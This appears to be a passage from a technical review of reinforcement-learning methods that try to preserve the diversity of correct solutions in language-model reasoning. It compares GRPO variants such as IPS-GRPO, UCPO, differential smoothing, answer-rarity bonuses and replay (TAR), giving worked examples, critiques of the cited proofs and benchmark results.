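Rejuvenation nearly halved accuracy before RL but raised accuracy after RL by 2.6 points. Averaging alone accounts for 2.1 of these points, and the effect of the neuron reset is small enough to be chance. The rejuvenated model did about as well as one that had stopped SFT after 2 epochs, so rejuvenation mainly helps developers who have already trained for too long. The rejuvenated model also gained the most from RL, although it started with an average mathematics accuracy of only 8.1%, just below the level at which most GRPO groups of eight stop producing updates.

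The results were similar but less consistent for Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks that require tools. Repairing an overtrained checkpoint raised accuracy after RL from 70.3% to 77.0% on retail tasks but lowered it from 19.9% to 17.5% on airline tasks.

Liu and colleagues show that the repaired model learns better during RL, but they report only Pass@1 afterward, which doesn't measure whether the model ends up more varied. The repair did raise entropy at the affected tokens before RL. Higher entropy alone doesn't guarantee better results, as Aphale and Liu's run with label smoothing showed, but here the added variety came from a working model rather than from spreading probability over the whole vocabulary.

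### Why recovery has to come from outside the RL update

If SFT has made a solution so rare that it never appears among the samples, REINFORCE and GRPO can raise its probability only as a side effect of training on other responses. Averaging the SFT model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint or the base model can make the solution more likely without sampling it or training on new solutions, but it can bring back only what the earlier model could do. A prefix supplies the start of the missing solution, and new SFT data, as in Olmo 3's second round of SFT, supplies whole solutions.

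Once these solutions reappear in the samples, RL can reinforce them, but it can also still remove the restored variety. Zhou and Li finetuned a Countdown model on up to four solutions per problem, which gave it a coverage of 0.709, and then trained it with ordinary GRPO for 500 steps. Over the last 100 steps, the entropy of its responses averaged only 0.085 nats.

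## Changes to the RL update that spread probability over correct answers

Averaging weights or improving the SFT data can restore diversity before RL, but ordinary GRPO can then remove it. Several researchers have therefore changed the RL update to give more weight to correct answers that have low probability. Most of these changes affect only answers the policy still samples, but replaying stored solutions can also bring back answers it no longer samples. The experiments tested whether the new updates protect diversity during RL, and none started from a model whose diversity SFT had measurably reduced.

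### Why the reward leaves the split open

With a binary check, the expected reward on one problem is

J(π) = Σ π(y) over all correct y = p.

Moving probability from one correct response to another leaves J unchanged at every accuracy, because it raises one term of the sum and lowers another by the same amount. Lochab and colleagues state this as a theorem for p = 1. The objective therefore doesn't determine how probability is divided among correct responses. That depends on where training starts, how an update moves the policy and which responses are sampled.

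Preferring one split to another requires another criterion, and Lochab and colleagues offer two, the first of which is robustness. If the s most likely of m correct answers stop working, a uniform policy keeps a fraction 1 − s/m of its successes, and any other policy keeps less. With three correct answers, losing the most likely one leaves 67% of the successes under equal shares and 2% under shares of 98:1:1.

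Their second criterion adds an entropy bonus with weight α. They state that if α is small enough, the optimal policy is uniform over the correct answers and gives wrong ones zero probability. This theorem is false, because the optimum gives each wrong answer e^(−1/α) times the probability of a correct one, which is positive for every α > 0. The proof assumes that moving a small probability ε onto a wrong answer changes the entropy by at most a constant times ε. The change can be about ε log(1/ε), which exceeds any constant times ε once ε is small enough. With 3 correct answers, 17 wrong ones and α = 0.1, the wrong answers hold only 0.03% of the probability in total, but a language model can produce far more wrong responses, so their share could be larger.

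### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose inverse probability scaling (IPS), which divides the reward of each sampled answer by that answer's probability. In the bandit, the learner samples arm k with probability p_k and receives r_k/p_k, so the average change in the logit of arm i is

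η · Σ p_k · (r_k/p_k) · (1[i = k] − pᵢ) = η · (rᵢ − pᵢR), where R = Σ r_k.

The change is zero when pᵢ = rᵢ/R. With K correct arms and binary rewards, each correct arm then has a probability of 1/K and each wrong arm has a probability of 0. Until then, the gap between two correct arms changes by −ηK(p₁ − p₂), which reduces the more likely arm's lead.

Suppose two correct arms have probabilities of 45% and 5%, and a wrong arm has 50%. On average, REINFORCE changes their logits by +0.225η, +0.025η and −0.25η, while IPS changes them by +0.1η, +0.9η and −1.0η. The average IPS update equals ηR times the difference between the target distribution and the current one. This is also the gradient step for SFT on a dataset in which every correct answer appears equally often.

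The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates each answer's probability from its frequency in the group. In a group of eight with five samples of correct answer A, one of correct answer B and two wrong samples, GRPO gives each correct sample an advantage of +0.58. IPS-GRPO first scales the rewards to 1.6 for A, 8 for B and 0 for the wrong samples. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −0.17 for each A, +2.54 for B and −0.85 for each wrong sample. A receives a negative advantage because it makes up more than half of the group. Groups without errors also produce an update, as long as they contain at least two different correct answers.

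The estimated frequency of a sampled answer is at least 1/G, where G is the group size. An answer with a probability of 0.001 should have its reward multiplied by 1,000, but in a group of eight the factor is at most 8. The correction for a rare answer is therefore roughly proportional to how often it appears, and an answer that never appears gets no correction.

Sinha and colleagues tested IPS-GRPO on HypoSpace, a benchmark with a complete list of valid answers for each problem. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 Instruct model and measured what fraction of the valid answers appeared in its samples. They compared IPS-GRPO with methods including FlowRL, which trains a policy to match a distribution proportional to the reward.

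| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These are the largest gains that any of the modified updates achieved, but they depend on the settings. On causal graphs, IPS-GRPO found 17.6% of the answers with groups of four, hardly more than GRPO. The 43.9% in the table is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and frequency limit. Sinha and colleagues don't report how many answers the model found before RL, so the results don't show whether IPS-GRPO added variety or only prevented a loss. On a molecule-design task with graded rewards, replacing the learning rule of an established method with IPS-GRPO raised the number of different high-scoring molecules from 5,695 to 7,371.

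IPS balances probability across final answers, but it doesn't balance the different ways of reaching each answer. In a grid experiment with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7, IPS-GRPO kept both endpoints but settled on a few paths to each. When a mathematics problem has one right answer, all correct samples count as the same outcome and have the same scaled reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the scaling, so IPS-GRPO is identical to GRPO if wrong answers earn zero. Using IPS to balance solution methods would require a way to recognise the method used in each response.

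### Whether collapse is inevitable under an entropy bonus or KL penalty

Sinha and colleagues also claim that maximising expected reward leads to collapse whatever the entropy bonus or KL penalty. Their proof uses the equation

rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂,

where a is an answer's reward minus the policy's average. The derivation contains only the expected reward. Adding an entropy bonus or a KL penalty changes the objective, and with it the equation.

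For two correct answers and almost no errors, an entropy bonus with weight α adds about

−2α · p₁p₂ · log(p₁/p₂),

which narrows the gap. At a split of 90/10 with α = 0.01, this term outweighs the pull towards the leader once the error rate falls below about 0.5%. A KL penalty similarly moves the optimum to the reference policy's shares. The claim is therefore false as a statement about these objectives, although a weak penalty can still fail in practice. GRPO collapsed in the grid experiments despite an entropy bonus, and it found few answers on HypoSpace despite a KL penalty.

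The argument for exponential growth also treats the advantage as constant, although the advantage of a correct answer shrinks with the error rate.

### Shifting advantage within the correct set

Lochab and colleagues keep the binary reward and add a penalty for unequal shares. Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), maximises

log p − τ · KL(uniform ‖ shares),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Both terms are at most zero, and both reach zero only when the policy makes no errors and all correct answers have equal shares. That policy is therefore the unique optimum for every τ above zero. If s₁ and s₂ are the shares of two correct bandit arms, the exact gradient changes the gap between their logits at the rate

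(q − τ) · (s₁ − s₂).

With the default τ of 0.2, the leader pulls ahead while the error rate is above 20% and falls back once it is below.

In practice, UCPO redistributes GRPO's advantages. If a group has n correct responses with an advantage of A⁺ each, response i receives n · A⁺ · wᵢ instead, where

wᵢ = (1 − τ)/n + τ · (1/πᵢ) / Σ (1/πⱼ)

and πᵢ is the policy's probability of response i. The weights add up to 1, so the total advantage of the correct responses stays the same. In the group with five samples of A, one of B and two wrong ones, suppose the policy's probabilities match the frequencies. Each A then gets +0.53 instead of +0.58, and B gets +0.81.

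B's single sample now counts for more, but A's five samples still total 2.66, compared with 0.81 for B, so A's logit rises more. In large groups, UCPO's average update widens the gap between two correct answers at (1 − τ) times GRPO's rate, so τ = 0.2 slows this widening by 20% but never reverses the lead. The update differs from the exact gradient because of the wrong samples, whose negative advantages raise the logits of all other answers in proportion to their probability. This helps the leader and cancels the intended correction. Groups without errors can't make up for this because their A⁺ is zero.

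Lochab and colleagues compared the updates in a toy policy with 20 possible outputs, 3 of them correct. They ran GRPO for 300 steps from three initial splits of probability among the correct outputs, with five random seeds each. When the split started at 4:2:1, the entropy of the shares fell to 16% of its maximum, which implies that the largest share grew to about 96%. When it started at 1.5:1.2:1, the entropy fell to 32%, which implies a largest share of about 90%. In both cases, the output that started with the largest share came to dominate in every run. When the shares started equal, one output still came to dominate in every run, but which one varied.

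UCPO kept the probabilities of the three correct outputs nearly equal and left almost none on wrong ones. A global entropy bonus also kept the correct outputs balanced, but larger bonuses put more probability on wrong outputs. The bandit calculation is compatible with UCPO preserving an even split, but it doesn't explain how the update could turn a 4:2:1 split into equal shares, unless the toy implementation differs from the published formula.

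The theory treats each y as a cluster of solutions that share a strategy, but in language models the weights use the probabilities of individual responses. Two long responses can easily differ by 10 in log-probability, which makes their inverse probabilities differ by a factor of 22,000. The least likely response then receives nearly all of the τ term. With six correct responses and τ = 0.2, its advantage doubles while the advantages of the other five fall by 20%. That response may be the least likely only because it is longer or has unusual wording.

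On five mathematics benchmarks, UCPO nevertheless improved average Pass@64 over GRPO for all three models. The last column gives the best result among five other methods for preserving diversity, including entropy bonuses and training directly on Pass@k.

| Starting model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO | Pass@64, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% | 77.9% |
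| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 72.4% |

The gain over GRPO is 3.5 to 4.8 points, but the lead over the best alternative is less than one point. The largest single improvement, 13 points on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-7B, amounts to four problems. The gain also depends on the strength of the penalty. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average Pass@64 on four of the benchmarks was 81.9% with GRPO, but it was higher at τ = 0.2 (84.5%) and lower at τ = 0.5 (80.9%).

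The share of formulas in correct solutions that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem also rose, from 18.2% to 21.5%. A change in notation alone can raise this measure, even if the approach is the same. The comparison also doesn't give the starting models' scores, so we can't tell whether UCPO restored any lost diversity.

### Treating correct and wrong responses differently

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, start from RL with a KL penalty towards the initial policy. They attribute the loss of diversity to two biases. The first, "reinforcement bias", means that a correct response gains probability in proportion to its initial probability. The proof relies on the optimum under a KL penalty, which multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. For example, if correct responses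 A and B start at 45% and 5%, a wrong answer starts at 50%, and the penalty's weight β is 0.5, then at the optimum A has 79.3%, B has 8.8% and the wrong answer has 11.9%. A gains nine times as many percentage points as B, but the ratio of A to B is still 9 to 1, so reinforcement bias doesn't reduce diversity among the correct responses.

The second, "selection bias", can cause a large loss of diversity when a batch misses a correct answer. Gai and colleagues consider a single batch of samples from the initial policy and reward only the correct responses in it. In a batch of eight, the correct answers A and B appear with probabilities of 99% and 34%. If B is missing, training treats it like a wrong answer, and at the new optimum the ratio of A to B is 67 to 1. Real RL keeps drawing new batches, so B may still be sampled later.

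Their remedy, differential smoothing, changes the advantage A of each response to

- A − γ_p · log π(y) if the response is correct,
- A + γ_n · log π(y) if it is wrong.

Log-probabilities are negative, so an unlikely correct response gets a larger bonus and an unlikely wrong response gets a larger penalty. With γ_p = 0.03, the value for Countdown, correct responses with log-probabilities of −20 and −30 get bonuses of 0.6 and 0.9. These bonuses also apply in groups without errors, where GRPO and UCPO make no change. Because log π(y) is a sum over tokens, the formula favours longer correct responses as well as rarer ones.

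Setting the average update to zero shows how differential smoothing changes each correct answer's share of the probability. If the bonus uses the initial policy's probabilities, as in the theory, each share at the optimum is proportional to its initial value raised to the power 1 − γ_p/β. The practical algorithm uses the current policy's probabilities, which changes the power to β/(β + γ_p). If γ_p = β and two correct answers start with a 90/10 split, the split becomes 50/50 in the theory and 75/25 with the practical algorithm. Differential smoothing can therefore make the shares more even than they were when RL began, which a KL penalty towards the starting model can't do.

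Gai and colleagues' main theorem compares this approach with a bonus that treats correct and wrong responses alike. They measure diversity by a normalised variance, which is lower for more diverse policies. As printed, however, the inequality gives their method a variance at least as high as the bonus's, which would make it no more diverse. The proof uses the same ratio γ/β for both methods, which makes their probability shares identical. The proof therefore supports higher accuracy at equal diversity, not an improvement in both.

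The experiments covered Countdown and five mathematics benchmarks. In mathematics, differential smoothing raised Pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points and Pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points compared with GRPO. Gai and colleagues also compared the trained models with the starting model, using up to 8,192 samples per problem, a comparison missing from the UCPO results. The table gives the change from the starting model in percentage points.

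| k | GRPO | Differential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 16 | +7.5 | +7.4 |
| 128 | +10.3 | +9.8 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 4,096 | −2.6 | +1.9 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

GRPO fell below the starting model between 2,048 and 3,072 samples, while differential smoothing stayed above it throughout. Between 16 and 128 samples, GRPO was slightly better than differential smoothing. The scores at high sample counts are good evidence that differential smoothing protects coverage during RL, but they don't measure how evenly the model divides its correct responses among solution methods.

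The same study found that an ordinary entropy bonus helped more on tasks whose problems have more correct solutions. The bonus changed Pass@8 by −9.0% on logic puzzles with an average of 1.5 solutions, −6.0% on mathematics problems with 3.7, +1.0% on an easier form of Countdown with 6.5, and +3.4% on the full version with 15.7. With only four tasks, other differences between them could explain the pattern, but it fits the theory, since most of the added entropy goes to wrong answers when few correct alternatives exist.

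### Bonuses for rare final answers

Methods that redistribute advantage among correct responses can't help on a problem the model never solves. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compared a model during RL with its unchanged starting model, drawing the same number of samples from each. On questions not yet solved, the model undergoing RL produced fewer different answers. It was also ahead at first in the number of training questions solved at least once, but eventually fell behind.

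GRPO gets no reward signal from a question with no correct samples, so the loss of variety on these questions must have come from training on other questions, which changes the shared weights. This is more direct evidence of interference between questions than a fall in average Pass@k, which could come from sharpening the model's distribution on each question separately.

Song and colleagues add a bonus that depends on the final answer. Their historical version uses

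b = min(1, 1/√N),

where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question during training. They found fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, so counting them is practical. This bonus alone helped the model solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve test results, perhaps because it kept rewarding answers already known to be wrong. Subtracting a constant worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a positive signal until its fourth appearance and a negative one after it.

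A second version looks only at the current group and gives response i the penalty

−(number of other responses with the same answer) / G.

If five of the eight responses in a group give the same answer, each of those five receives a penalty of 0.5, while a response whose answer appears only once receives no penalty.

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B. Both the historical bonus with a constant and the group penalty beat GRPO on nearly all test measures, with k up to 32. The group penalty gave better Pass@k at large k by the end of training. For the Qwen model, they also counted how many different answers appeared in groups of eight.

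| Method | Solved questions | Unsolved questions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.28 | 4.81 |
| Historical bonus | 2.27 | 4.86 |
| Group penalty | 2.28 | 5.39 |

The extra variety occurs only on unsolved questions, where trying more answers can lead to a first success. On a solved question with one right answer, any additional answer is wrong. All correct solutions receive the same bonus whatever their method, so the bonuses don't balance strategies. They are best suited to keeping a model from repeating the same wrong answer.

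Their bandit analysis models reasoning traces as K arms, which lead to a much smaller number m of final answers. In the worst case, knowing which arms share an answer doesn't help, and the learner's total loss can grow with K. If finding an answer once lets the learner recognise all other arms that lead to it, the total loss after T steps is at most about √(mT log T), which doesn't depend on K. Exploring by final answer therefore helps only if training on one solution generalises to others with the same answer.

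### Replaying solutions from before RL

Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, train on stored solutions, which don't have to appear in the current samples. Before RL, their method, Targeted Adaptive Replay (TAR), draws 128 responses per problem from the starting model and keeps up to three correct ones whose embeddings are far apart. During RL, it adds an SFT loss on these responses, but only when RL has made them less likely.

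For each token of a stored response, let δ be its log-probability under the starting model minus its log-probability under the current one. The token's weight in the loss is

max(0, 1 − e^(−δ)).

If a token's probability has fallen from 50% to 10%, its weight is 0.8. If it has stayed the same or risen, the weight is zero. The same formula, applied to the response's average δ, scales the loss for the whole response. TAR stops training on a response once it is as likely per token as it was at the start, whereas replay of solutions discovered during RL keeps training on every stored strategy. TAR is therefore meant to preserve the starting model's behaviour rather than equalise the strategies.

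Li and colleagues motivate the method with simulations of a policy over 300 responses, including two groups of correct ones. They ran GRPO 900 times with various group sizes, initial imbalances and KL penalties. In 832 runs, one of the correct groups became so rare within 1,000 updates that it supplied fewer than one sample per update on average. Only 2.6% of these groups returned above that level within the next 200 updates. Because 200 updates is short compared with the recovery times in the bandit, this shows that recovery is slow, but not that it is impossible. The optimal policy under the KL penalty keeps both groups, but the penalty didn't bring training back to that policy within the 200 updates.

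They then trained two Qwen2.5 Instruct models on the MATH training set. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks. Equation diversity is the fraction of distinct equations among eight responses, including wrong ones.

| Model | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Equation diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Before RL | 20.9% | 44.2% | 0.513 |
| 0.5B | GRPO | 24.8% | 45.4% | 0.442 |
| 0.5B | TAR | 24.9% | 46.9% | 0.484 |
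| 1.5B | Before RL | 36.7% | 59.9% | 0.482 |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 37.9% | 60.2% | 0.401 |
| 1.5B | TAR | 41.2% | 61.1% | 0.435 |

TAR prevented 59% of GRPO's loss of equation diversity in the smaller model and 41% in the larger one, without reducing accuracy. Li and colleagues also counted a correct solution from the starting model as forgotten if training made it at least ten times less likely. With TAR, the model forgot at most 4% of solutions, including on MATH-500 problems it had not trained on, so the effect must have spread beyond the stored text.

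The adjustable scale for whole responses was necessary. When Li and colleagues removed it, the larger model's equation diversity was 0.476, almost the same as before RL, but its Pass@1 fell to 38.5%. The replay loss kept the model so close to its starting point that the model learned little.

### Returning answers that are no longer sampled

The table sorts the methods by what they can act on and gives the models from which their developers started RL.

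| Method | Answers it can reinforce | Starting models in language experiments |
|---|---|---|
| IPS-GRPO | Different final answers in a group | Instruction-tuned |
| UCPO | Sampled correct responses, when the group also has errors | Two finetuned on DeepSeek-R1 solutions, one base |
| Differential smoothing | All sampled correct responses | Base and instruction-tuned |
| Outcome-based exploration | Sampled final answers, mainly on unsolved problems | One instruction-tuned, one base |
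| TAR | Stored solutions, sampled or not | Instruction-tuned |

The instruction-tuned models had been through SFT, but the experiments didn't measure how much diversity they had lost in it. The two DeepSeek-distilled models were also SFT checkpoints, and Matsutani and colleagues had found that SFT greatly increased the number of correct solution clusters in models of this kind. The evidence therefore supports all five methods only as ways to protect diversity during RL. Mesh Learning, which prompts the model with hints for different solution methods, can also make a rare strategy appear in the samples, and weight interpolation can do this before RL starts.

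TAR could in principle reverse losses from SFT if its stored solutions and reference probabilities came from the model before SFT. Li and colleagues took both from the checkpoint where RL began. If SFT reduced a strategy's probability to 0.0001, 128 samples from that checkpoint have only a 1.3% chance of including it. If the model before SFT used the strategy 10% of the time, 128 samples from that model almost certainly include it, though the selection step must also keep it for replay. Once replay has made the strategy common enough to sample, IPS could even out the strategies' shares if the checker can distinguish them.
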